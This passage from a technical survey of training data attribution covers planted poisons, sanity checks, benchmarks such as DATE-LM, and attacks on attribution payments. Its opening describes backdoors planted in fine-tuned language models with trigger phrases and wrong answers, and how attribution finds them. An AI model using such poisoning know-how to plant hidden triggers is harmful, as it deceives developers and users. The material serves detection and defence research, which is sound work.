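Another safeguard is to include harmless examples that look like the poisons. In a second experiment from *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 clean science questions, 500 poisoned ones and 500 controls. The poisons and controls contained the same trigger phrases, but the poisons had the heading "Review Set" and a wrong answer, while the controls had the heading "Practice Set" and the right answer. Ranking examples by gradient length, a simple measure of oddness, gave an AUPRC of 0.12, about the same as chance. Representation similarity reached 0.49, but controls made up 21% of its top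 500, twice the share expected by chance. TracIn reached 0.87 when attributing the logit of the attacker's answer, with almost no controls in its top 500, and 0.48 when attributing the loss.

Retraining the model without TracIn's top 500 examples cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 5%, the same as removing all 500 poisons. TracIn had found only 84% of the poisons, but the 80 or so that remained were too few to sustain the attack. This result is stronger evidence than the AUPRC because it confirms that the selected examples caused the behavior. The methods ranked differently on Llama-3.1-8B, which learned a weaker backdoor. On that model, representation similarity scored 0.63 and TracIn 0.46.

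The planted examples may also not be the only cause. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that has little or no effect alone but creates a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. Adding more clean examples to a fixed set of poisons strengthened the effect. This may be because, without clean examples for contrast, the model associates the behavior with the whole task rather than the trigger. High scores for the clean examples would then be correct, but a benchmark that accepts only the poisons would count them as errors.

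## Sanity checks that need no retraining on altered data

Planting a cause means altering the data and training a new model on it. Other checks take less compute. They test for properties that any reasonable set of scores should have, and most of them work on an existing model. Failing one is a reason to look for a fault, but scores that contain no information about influence can also pass, so passing proves little.

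Hanawa and colleagues proposed three such requirements for classifiers:

- *Identical-class test*: the highest-ranked training example should have the class that the model predicted for the query. If the model calls a picture a cat, the top training picture should have the label "cat".
- *Identical-subclass test*: merge the original classes at random into two groups, A and B, and train a model to tell the groups apart. The top example should come from the query's original class. For a cat in group A, another cat passes and a truck from group A fails.
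- *Model randomization test*: compute the scores with the trained model, then again with random parameters in place of the trained ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores should be close to zero.

Only the subclass test needs a new training run. The randomization test checks faithfulness, while the two class tests check plausibility. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people who are shown a dog as the reason for the answer "cat" may stop trusting a model that is right. Their argument is about users, and a method can fail the class test and still be accurate, because a picture of a dog may really have changed the prediction.

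They applied the tests to 14 measures on six datasets of images, text and tables, using logistic regression and neural networks. The last two columns show the average share of queries that passed:

| Measure | Randomization | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw inputs | failed | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.87 | 0.74 |
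| Dot product, last hidden layer | failed | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Relative influence functions | passed | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Grad-Dot | passed | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Grad-Cos | passed | 0.996 | 0.75 |

Comparing raw inputs doesn't use the model, so it always fails the randomization test, with a correlation of 1. Comparing all hidden layers gave a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST, probably because even a random network turns similar images into similar activations. The line between passing and failing is somewhat arbitrary, though. Comparing the last hidden layer passed despite a correlation of 0.60 on one of the tabular datasets.

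Influence functions easily passed the randomization test, as random numbers would, but on CIFAR-10 their top example had the right class for only 10% of queries, the rate expected from random choice among ten classes. On average, they also did worse on the class tests than a comparison of raw inputs. On MNIST, the cosine between raw pixels passed both class tests for about 95% of queries, so a high score on MNIST is not evidence that a method uses the model.

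### Why long gradients reach the top

A dot product multiplies the lengths of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. Write $\phi_q$ for the query's vector and $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ for those of two training examples. Since a cosine is at most 1, example j outranks example i whenever

$$\lVert\phi_j\rVert\cos(\phi_q,\phi_j)>\lVert\phi_i\rVert,$$

however well i matches the query. This is how photographs outranked the planted zeros in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments.

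Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, where the few images with very long gradients topped the rankings for queries of many classes.

Influence functions are also dot products between gradients, with each gradient first multiplied by $H^{-1/2}$. Dividing by the lengths of these vectors gives *relative influence functions*. With a small network on MNIST, this raised the share of queries that passed the class test from 9% to 82%. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 10% to 12%, so the length of the gradients can't fully explain the failure there.

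### Passing with the label alone

Grad-Cos does well on the class test partly because a training example's gradient depends on its label. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that

$$\text{Grad-Cos}(z,z')=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x'),$$

where x is the input and r is the *residual*, the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. The cosine between two residuals is never negative when the labels match, but it can be negative when they differ.

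This makes the test very easy to pass, even with an untrained model. If the model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, two residuals with the same label are identical, so their cosine is 1, and two with different labels have a cosine of −1/9. When the inputs are pixel values, which can't be negative, the top example always has the query's label, so Grad-Cos would pass the class test perfectly.

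An even simpler method could look up the predicted class and return random training examples with that label. It would always pass the class test. It would probably pass the randomization test too, because a random network's predictions are mostly unrelated to the trained network's, so the correlation would average about zero.

This method does fail the subclass test. If each group contains five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, choosing at random within the predicted group finds the right original class about 20% of the time. Grad-Cos found it for 43% of queries with a small network and 54% with a larger one. The residuals alone did about as well as chance, so the additional information must come from the rest of the gradient.

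But the subclass test requires that the model itself distinguishes the original classes. If a model could learn group A without separating cats from trucks, a faithful method shouldn't separate them either. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the models' internal activations and found fairly clear clusters for MNIST but only vague ones for CIFAR-10, so part of the low success rate on CIFAR-10 may be due to the models. The result also depends on looking only at the top example. When all of the top ten had to come from the right subclass, Grad-Cos succeeded for 1% of queries with the small network.

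### The same examples for every query

If a method returns the same few training examples for every query, its scores provide little information about any particular prediction. *Top-k cardinality* measures this by counting the distinct examples that appear in the top k for at least one query and dividing by the largest possible number. With 10,000 queries and k = 5, that maximum is 50,000.

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) introduced both this count and relative influence functions. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ordinary influence functions returned only 4,869 distinct examples, a cardinality of about 0.10. Many of these were outliers or mislabeled images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.51. Relative influence functions returned 26,430 distinct examples, with an average probability of 0.93.

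Scores with low cardinality can still be correct. Barshan and colleagues also trained logistic regression on MNIST, removed the top example for each of 100 queries in turn, and retrained with the same seed. Removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence functions changed the model's parameters and its losses on the training set about ten times as much as removing those chosen by the relative version. The repeated examples did affect many predictions, so someone debugging the model would want to see them, even if they explain any single prediction poorly.

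A high cardinality is equally weak evidence of accuracy. Choosing five random images of the predicted class for each of the 10,000 queries would yield about 31,600 distinct images, more than relative influence functions returned.

### Known shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that helps a model on its usual data but has nothing to do with the task. To test whether attribution methods can trace one, Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) drew a yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate pictures in Tiny ImageNet. When the model classifies a picture with a box as a pomegranate, a method should rank the training pictures with boxes highest. Their software toolkit for evaluating attribution methods, *quanda*, measures this with the AUPRC and lets users leave out queries for which the box probably made no difference. This version requires altered training data, but the test also works with a known shortcut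 in an existing dataset.

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each, and pictures with boxes make up 0.1% of the data, so a random ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.001. Ranking all the pomegranates first, in random order, would raise this to about 0.2. A method therefore has to score well above 0.2 to show that it can detect the shortcut and not just the class.

### Stability across seeds

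Another check is to train the model again with a different seed and see whether the scores stay similar. Panda and colleagues did this for influence functions, TracIn and TRAK with a small network on part of MNIST. They compared the sets of examples each method selected in different runs using the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two runs each select 100 examples and share 50, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. All three methods had low consistency when only the order of the data changed.

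Results are better in other settings. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) attributes the behavior of models for tabular data to synthetic training tasks. It reports stability scores across seeds and checkpoints of 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for representation similarity. Although each method was fairly stable, the methods could still disagree with each other about which tasks mattered.

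The random seed can also change whether a method appears to work. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tests whether gradients reveal which outputs taught a model a behavior during reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own outputs. Across three seeds with otherwise identical settings, the gradient's length and direction each did better than chance on two seeds, but not the same two. For one seed, generating new outputs from the same trained model lowered the AUC for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

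### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues respond to this instability by changing the definition of influence. Their definition involves many training runs, some with a certain example and some without it. The easier it is to guess from only a model's loss on the query whether the example was missing, the more influence the example has.

Let α be the share of runs with the example in which the statistician wrongly reports it missing, and β the share of runs without it in which the statistician fails to notice. If the best possible test follows the pattern for two bell curves of equal width, a single number describes the influence:

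$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, μ is 1.64. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, which is no better than guessing, μ is 0. Panda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, combining many small training steps leads to this pattern, which is why one number can be enough. They give μ a sign to separate helpful from harmful examples.

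The f-INE algorithm avoids repeated training runs. At intervals during training, it compares the query's gradient with the average gradient of a random batch that includes the example, and with the average gradient of a batch that doesn't. It subtracts the corresponding values computed from an auxiliary model to reduce correlations between the measurements, then estimates μ from how well the two sets of measurements can be told apart. But the model trains on the example throughout, so f-INE never takes measurements from a model trained without it, even though the definition compares training with and without the example.

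When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on instructions that included some slanted against Joe Biden, f-INE ranked more than 60% of the slanted instructions in its top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS. Across three seeds, f-INE's scores also had a *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) 64% lower than LESS's. This measure can be misleading, since adding 10 to every score would lower it without changing the ranking. f-INE tries many thresholds and keeps the μ furthest from zero, so some of its advantage may come from larger averages. f-INE found about as many mislabeled MNIST images as TracIn did, even though its selections had been much more consistent under reshuffling.

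### Stable but wrong

A method can be perfectly stable across seeds and still be wrong, as when it ranks documents by length. The randomization test would catch that method, but it would miss an influence function with its sign reversed, which is as stable as the correct version but ranks the most harmful examples first.

Real methods can also be more stable than the effects they are meant to estimate. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* tested whether scores differed consistently from zero across initializations, using 150 training images of three handwritten digits. The average p-value was 0.331 for true leave-one-out effects and 0.003 for Grad-Cos. Even the measured effect of one additional training step, which Grad-Cos is meant to approximate, had a p-value of 0.254. Grad-Cos's dependence on labels may explain much of the difference, because two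 images with the same label tend to have a positive cosine whatever the seed.

Scores that vary between training runs may still be correct. True leave-one-out effects vary greatly between initializations, and Ilyas and Engstrom deliberately attribute the behavior of one particular model, so such scores should change when the model changes. It is fairer to require that scores for an average over seeds stabilize as more models go into the average, and that scores for a single model stay nearly the same when recomputed on that model.

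### Catching broken implementations

The usual reply to these objections is that checks that need little compute can catch programming errors before anyone trains hundreds of models to compute an LDS. Suppose the code shuffles the training data after computing the scores, so that each score is matched to the wrong image. With ten equally large classes, Grad-Cos would then pass the class test for about 10 of 100 queries instead of 99. If the code reuses stored scores from an earlier model, the randomization test gives a correlation of 1. If a few extreme gradients dominate every ranking, the cardinality is low.

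A method may also fail because it was simplified to reduce computation. In their demonstration, Bareeva and colleagues ran TRAK with a single model, although it is designed for several, and computed influence functions and TracIn only for the last layer. They warn that both choices worsen the attributions, so poor results in that setup are evidence against the simplified versions but not necessarily against the full methods.

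## Success in practical tasks as evidence

Attribution scores may pass every sanity check and still be of no practical use. A more demanding test is to use the scores to choose training data and see whether the model improves. If a method correctly identifies the examples that help a model with math questions, training on those examples should help more than training on a random sample. If it correctly identifies the examples that taught a model to give toxic answers, deleting them and retraining should make the model safer. Another practical test is to use the scores to find mislabeled examples.

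Tests on practical tasks measure something people want, and most take far fewer training runs than an LDS. But a method can do well on a task for reasons unrelated to influence. For example, a filter that keeps well-written web pages may improve a language model without using any information about that model. A better math score also doesn't show which training examples caused it, whereas a benchmark with invented facts, such as CATT, has an answer key.

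Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, found an alternative explanation of this kind for LESS, which compares rescaled gradients by their cosine. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice from A to D, and structured computer-readable text, and compared the gradients of the resulting 35 datasets. Datasets with the same answer format had a cosine near 0.4 (after a correction for noise), even if their questions came from different benchmarks, while datasets with the same questions in different formats had a cosine near zero. LESS's published selections also favored examples whose answer format matched the benchmark's. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LESS picked examples with letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would predict.

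Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on examples with letter answers can raise a multiple-choice score, so LESS may have correctly identified which examples would help. But a higher score doesn't show that those examples teach the required knowledge. A filter that kept only multiple-choice questions might have raised the score as much.

A method can also give better task results than another while predicting loss much less accurately. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) ranked a pool of instructions by similarity to a target task, divided the ranking into tenths, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. The closer tenths reliably gave a lower loss on the target queries when the ranking came from LESS, but not when it came from a general text encoder. Yet the encoder's closest tenth gave better task results than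 LESS's on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

### Three tasks in one benchmark

*DATE-LM*, by Jiao, Pan and colleagues, compares attribution methods on three practical tasks. A method scores the training examples for a set of reference examples, and the benchmark then selects a subset by score:

- *Data selection*: choose data for further pretraining or for fine-tuning, train on it, and measure accuracy on standard tests.
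- *Toxicity and bias filtering*: find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. The measure is the AUPRC.
- *Factual attribution*: find the altered training examples behind a false answer. The measures are Recall@50 and the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct example.

The models are Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attribution methods include Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos, LESS, EK-FAC and DataInf, a faster approximation to influence functions. They also include MATES, a small network that predicts how much one training step on an example would lower the loss on the reference text. EK-FAC and DataInf took too much memory and compute for Llama-3.1-8B. The baselines are BM25, representation similarity and, depending on the task, classifiers for educational or unsafe text.

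### Choosing training data

For the pretraining task, Jiao and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on web text for 10,000 or 30,000 steps. Each method then chose 100,000 passages from a pool of a million, and the model trained on them for another 200 steps. The reference text was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The outcome was the average accuracy on seven other tests:

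| Selection method | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps | Compute relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Grad-Cos | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

Every method beat random selection, but by at most about one point. Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by up to 0.1, so many of the differences between methods are too small to interpret. Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores to make the selections more diverse, and reported each method at its best noise level. Random selection had no noise level to tune, which gives the other methods a small advantage. After 10,000 steps, more than 60% of every method's gain came from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

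A further experiment directly measured what MATES estimates, by taking a training step on a single example and recording the change in the reference loss. Selecting passages by this measured effect gave an average of 50.36 after 30,000 steps. The educational-value classifier, which uses no information about the model, did better, with 50.63. One likely reason is that the loss on LAMBADA poorly predicts accuracy on the seven other tests.

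The fine-tuning task avoids this mismatch, because the reference examples come from the target test itself. Each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, with general knowledge (MMLU), school math (GSM8K) or difficult reasoning problems (BBH) as the target:

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, three samples | 59.4 to 60.9 | 59.1 to 60.1 | 65.3 to 66.3 |
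| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ (uses all tokens) | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Both gradient methods scored below the random average on all three tests, while RDS+, a version of representation similarity, ranked first on two of them with about half the compute. LESS used one checkpoint instead of the three in its original design, so its result is mainly evidence against the simplified version.

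DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* accept results from other researchers, but they list only the methods from the paper and a row named "test" with 0.3 in every column. The pretraining leaderboards average nine tests instead of the paper's seven, and they rank the methods differently. After 10,000 steps, representation similarity is first with 46.00 and Grad-Cos is second with 45.98. MATES, which came first in the paper, is fourth with 45.76, although its individual results also differ slightly from those in the paper.

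### Filtering unsafe examples

The filtering task has two versions. In the easier one, all the other conversations are ordinary. The harder one adds 66 to 121 safe responses to harmful requests, such as refusals, which resemble the unsafe examples in topic and wording. The AUPRC, averaged over three sources of unsafe examples, was:

| Method | Model | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
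| Wildguard (safety classifier) | its own | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Representation similarity | Pythia-1B | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| LESS | Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC | Pythia-1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Grad-Dot | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |

The refusals barely affected Wildguard, but the attribution methods flagged many of them as unsafe. On the largest model, representation similarity performed clearly better than Wildguard in the easier version but clearly worse in the harder one.

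The choice of query made an even larger difference. In the main experiments, the queries were unsafe examples held out from the same source as the examples to be found. Every gradient method then found the examples from JailbreakBench, one of the three sources, almost perfectly on Pythia-1B (AUPRC of at least 0.999). When Jiao and colleagues used the model's own unsafe responses as queries instead, the AUPRC fell below 0.01, which is about chance. This failure matters more than the earlier success because people use attribution to explain what a model did. The success may just reflect how similar the JailbreakBench examples are to each other.

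They also removed the 30 examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and had GPT-4o rate its responses to harmful requests. Removing the examples chosen by LESS gave the lowest share of responses with the worst rating for all nine combinations of model and source, including those with Llama-3.1-8B, where representation similarity had been far better at finding unsafe examples. The model apparently learned more from some unsafe examples than from others, but the AUPRC counts them all equally.

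Nine wins out of nine are unlikely to be luck, but the individual results are noisy. Removing the 30 examples chosen by representation similarity raised the share for Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench from 60% to 74%. Each figure averages five rounds of responses, apparently from a single trained model. The comparison also lacks a control with 30 random examples removed.

### How the task design reversed a ranking

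Jiao and colleagues designed the factual task in response to FTRACE, which favors word matching. In their version, half of the training examples whose answer is a certain name, such as "Italy", give a false answer, such as "Canada". The queries are about other facts, for instance where the businessman Pietro Ferrero died, to which the model now also answers "Canada". For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

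| Method | Recall@50, FTRACE | Recall@50, altered facts | False answers left after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.866 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.370 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.257 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.036 | 0.491 | 23.0% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.013 | 0.226 | 32.5% |

BM25 was far ahead on FTRACE and second to last on the altered facts. Jiao and colleagues consider the altered facts a fairer test because a method can't succeed just by matching words. But this test may favor gradient-based methods, because the altered examples share little with the query except the false answer, and gradients depend strongly on the answer.

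The last column comes from retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name. Grad-Cos and representation similarity had almost the same recall, but removing Grad-Cos's top ten eliminated nearly all false answers, while removing representation similarity's top ten left a fifth of them. Recall and retraining also gave conflicting results on FTRACE. After BM25's top ten were removed, the retrained model still answered 39% of the queries correctly, compared with 29% after LESS's were removed, although LESS had found almost none of the labeled sources.

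### The case for usefulness at matched cost

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper, argues that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. A ranking of documents helps only with the training run it came from, whereas a developer preparing the next run needs to know what kind of text to look for. Developers should therefore use attribution to propose a testable property of useful text, then build a filter that selects new data with that property. The filter has to beat simpler ones given the same total resources, including the compute used for attribution.

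The paper reports no new experiments. Its main example is a study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace a 160-million-parameter model's toxic output to its training documents. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 21%. The document scores reflected common function words and isolated odd tokens as well as toxic passages. After correcting for this, Coalson and colleagues suppressed about 2% of the tokens during training, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

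This case partly supports the argument, because acting on the scores exposed a fault in them and led to a better method. But it doesn't meet the proposed standard. As the position paper points out, the larger models were trained on the same text that the scores came from, and a comparison with lightweight toxicity classifiers at equal compute is still missing.

The paper outlines an experiment that would meet the standard. Researchers would derive a filter from attribution on one corpus, apply it to a separate one, and train a billion-parameter model on 10 billion of the selected tokens. The competing filters would use perplexity, quality ratings or text embeddings. If attribution took $C_{\text{disc}}$ of compute and a competing filter took $C_{\text{sel}}$, researchers could use the difference, $C_{\text{disc}}-C_{\text{sel}}$, to give the competing approach more training or to tune its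 data mixture. If the attribution-derived filter did not outperform the others for two different target abilities, that would refute the position at this scale.

Even success in a practical task would not show that the attribution scores were accurate. The paper notes that a successful change to the data doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right.

### Task results as a way to compare methods

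Park and colleagues considered practical tasks as a metric before they proposed the LDS. They called such tasks a potentially useful proxy but thought the results might depend too much on the task's details to compare methods across problems. Later evidence, including the reversals in *DATE-LM*, supports this concern. Nayak and colleagues also found that changing the pool of candidate instructions was enough for two representation-based methods to match or overtake LESS.

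The rule that turns scores into a selection can matter even more. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) used gradient scores to choose fine-tuning data for school math. Selecting examples by score, with quotas for each source and prompt length, beat random selection by 12.2 points. Removing the quotas lowered the result by 24.7 points, to 12.5 points below random. Taken separately, the two results would lead to opposite conclusions about the method.

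A developer can decide directly from a comparison at matched compute whether attribution is worth the compute it uses, even if nobody understands why the method wins. The same comparison is much weaker evidence that the scores correctly describe what a model learned from each document.

### Controls for a fair test

A task-based test should account for the compute each method uses. Computing an example's gradient takes about as much compute as training on that example. In *DATE-LM*'s pretraining task, Grad-Cos scored ten times as many passages as it selected, so it used 11 times as much total compute as random selection, enough to train the model on the whole pool.

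Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, compared data-selection methods by fine-tuning more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Once they counted the compute used for selection, methods based on gradients or perplexity were almost never the best use of compute, and simpler ones such as BM25 usually did better. They estimate that gradient-based selection is worthwhile when the model being trained is about ten times larger than the one that computes the scores. It can also be worthwhile when developers reuse the same gradients for many target tasks.

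Data selection can save compute even after counting the compute used for selection. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that needed a tenth of the training tokens used by a baseline without selection, and reduced GPU-hours 3.9-fold with selection included.

The comparison also needs random subsets of the same size as a baseline, because Nayak and colleagues found that these often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially when the subsets were large. It should include several random subsets, since the three in *DATE-LM* differed by 1.5 points on MMLU. BM25 and a text encoder should also be baselines, with the same selection rule as the attribution method. Kim and colleagues recommend a further baseline that controls for answer format, which would show how much of LESS's success comes from selecting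 examples with letter answers for a multiple-choice test.

Finally, the test needs several seeds, and the number depends on the task. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, school math results had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across training runs. With $R$ independent runs per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of $4.3\sqrt{2/R}$, which is 6.1 points for one run and 3.5 for three. Three runs are enough to detect a gap of 12 points but not one of 2 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would require 37 runs per method.

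## Resistance to manipulation as a test

When a company uses attribution scores to pay the people who supplied its training data, suppliers can earn more by raising their own scores. If the scores are used to assign blame for a harmful output, suppliers gain by lowering them. The tests so far don't cover this, and a high LDS on unmanipulated data doesn't show that a method would withstand it. A robustness test measures how far the scores move when someone deliberately tries to change them.

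### Suppliers who alter their data

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who updates a model periodically and pays data suppliers by attribution score. For each validation example, the developer pays a fixed sum for each of the 100 training examples with the highest scores. A supplier's *compensation share* is the fraction of these payments it receives. A dishonest supplier can't see the developer's training or validation sets, the model's parameters or any scores. It may make only small changes to real examples and must keep their labels. But most of the training data stays the same between updates, so information about the old model remains useful for the new one.

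The two attacks assume different knowledge. In the *shadow attack*, the supplier knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains, so it can test changes on imitation models. In the *outlier attack*, it can only query the current model, and it looks for changes that make the model less confident in an example's correct label. The payments after each attack, as a percentage of the honest payment, were:

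| Model and data | Attribution method | Shadow attack | Outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Influence functions | 456% | 644% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | Data Shapley | 286% | 195% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | TRAK | 417% | 596% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 217% | 185% |
| Small GPT, Shakespeare | TRAK | not tested | 263% |

A figure of 200% means the payment doubled, although the paper's abstract says the shadow attack inflates payments "by at least 200%", which would mean they at least tripled. The shadow attack still reached 206% on CIFAR-10 when the imitation models had a different architecture from the real model. Payments also at least doubled when the developer also trained on randomly transformed copies of the images, or when it paid only for influence on correct predictions.

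Some of these ratios overstate the effect of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, random changes of similar size raised the supplier's share from 0.95% to 1.25%. The outlier attack raised it to 1.76%, only 1.4 times what random changes achieved. A ratio can also be large because the honest share was tiny. In an MNIST experiment with 16,000 training images, the shadow attack multiplied the payment by 31, but only from 0.02% to 0.62%. A supplier of 100 images would earn about that much if every image earned the same.

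### Why outliers score highly

The outlier attack works because many attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores. Making the model less confident in an example's label usually makes the example's gradient larger, which can raise its score under influence functions and Grad-Dot. The shadow attack can benefit from the same weakness, because the supplier looks for changes that increase the dot product between gradients.

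The supplier makes these changes before the developer trains the new model, so the altered examples must still score highly after retraining. Wang and colleagues prove that, for influence functions and a strongly convex loss, changing one of n training examples shifts the scores by an amount of order 1/n. An altered example that scores highly on the old model will therefore score almost as highly on the new one.

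GAS and TrackStar ignore gradient length, so they might resist these attacks better, but Wang and colleagues didn't test them. Ignoring length may also make payments less fair, since a fair payment should presumably reflect the size of an example's effect. Gradient length can't explain every result, because both attacks also raised payments under Data Shapley, which averages an example's effect over many subsets of the data and doesn't use gradients.

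### Dishonest trainers and evaluators

The party that trains the model can also manipulate the scores. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a trainer who colludes with a data supplier. The trainer leaves the data unchanged and looks for a model that is about as accurate as an honestly trained one but gives the supplier's examples higher influence scores.

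They tested this with linear classifiers on top of a pretrained image network. For each of three datasets, they chose 50 random training images and tried to move each one to first place in the influence ranking. When they allowed test accuracy to fall by at most 3 percentage points, they succeeded for 64% of the images on CIFAR-10, 74% on Caltech-101 and 88% on Oxford-IIIT Pet. Without that limit, they succeeded for 85 to 94%, and accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points. Simply giving an image more weight in training never moved it to first place. They also proved that some datasets contain an example that no logistic regression model can rank in the top k, but this doesn't protect datasets in general.

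In one fairness setting, a developer uses influence scores from a base model to reweight the training data so that the final model treats groups more equally. The trainer can change the base model's parameters to distort the scores without changing any predicted class. On three standard fairness datasets, this increased the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between groups in how often the model makes the favorable prediction, by up to 16% compared with undistorted scores. The final model's accuracy stayed similar.

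Invented scores would be easier to detect than a manipulated model. In logistic regression with two classes, each score is the dot product of two vectors with d entries, where d is the number of input features. A table of scores for many queries and training examples therefore has at most d linearly independent rows, and invented scores would usually have more. An auditor can check this with about d queries.

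To detect a manipulated model, Yadav and colleagues suggest either cryptographic proofs of honest training or a check that the model is at a local minimum of the loss. The second check suits logistic regression, but it would also flag many honestly trained neural networks that have not fully converged.

An evaluator can shift payments without changing the data or the model. Diehl and Wilson (2025) showed this for Shapley values and related methods in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. These methods use subsets of all sizes, so the evaluator has to decide how to value a model trained on only a few examples, for instance whether to treat it as no better than an untrained one. On a credit dataset, this decision alone could change the median example's payment by about five times the average payment.

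Leave-one-out rankings avoid this problem because they involve no small subsets. They also stay the same if the evaluator replaces the mean squared error with its square root, a change that can reorder Shapley values. But leave-one-out effects give almost no credit to duplicated data, so they don't suit every payment scheme. Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties agree on the definition of usefulness or that regulators limit the choices. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could also pick whichever attribution method supports their claim.

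### When a higher score is correct

A supplier who alters an image to raise its score has not necessarily fooled the attribution method. The altered image may change the model more than the original would have, in which case it should score higher. Wang and colleagues measured payments but didn't retrain without the altered examples, so their results don't show whether the higher scores reflected real influence or were inflated.

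Write A for the supplier's honest data, A′ for the altered version and B for everyone else's data. The true effect of the honest data on the output that determines payment is

$$e(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(z_q,\theta(B\cup A))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(z_q,\theta(B))\big],$$

averaged over seeds, and likewise for A′. If s is the supplier's total score, the two quantities to compare are

$$G_{\text{score}}=\frac{s(A')}{s(A)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\text{effect}}=\frac{e(A')}{e(A)}.$$

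A doubled score is inflated if the effect stays the same, but it correctly reflects a larger influence if the effect also doubles.

Splitting a dataset between several accounts can raise the total score without any change in the true effect. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give the example of two suppliers whose data is useful only in combination. The Shapley value gives each of them half of the payment. If one supplier now splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs all three parts, each account gets a third. The supplier that cheated receives two thirds, although the model has exactly the same training data. With n equally indispensable suppliers and k accounts for the one that cheats, its payment grows by a factor of

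$$G_{\text{score}}=\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

For eight suppliers and three accounts, this factor is 2.4. In a simulated market of that size, the measured factor was 1.60, probably because the model could partly do without any one supplier.

Altered images can also truly influence a model while being of little use to the buyer. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) measured *label memorization*, which is how much more often a model gives an image its assigned label when trained with that image than when trained without it. They estimated it by training 100 models per experiment. With a VGG-11 network, transforming ten images into strange-looking versions raised their memorization by 0.62 on MNIST, 0.58 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.43 on CIFAR-10.

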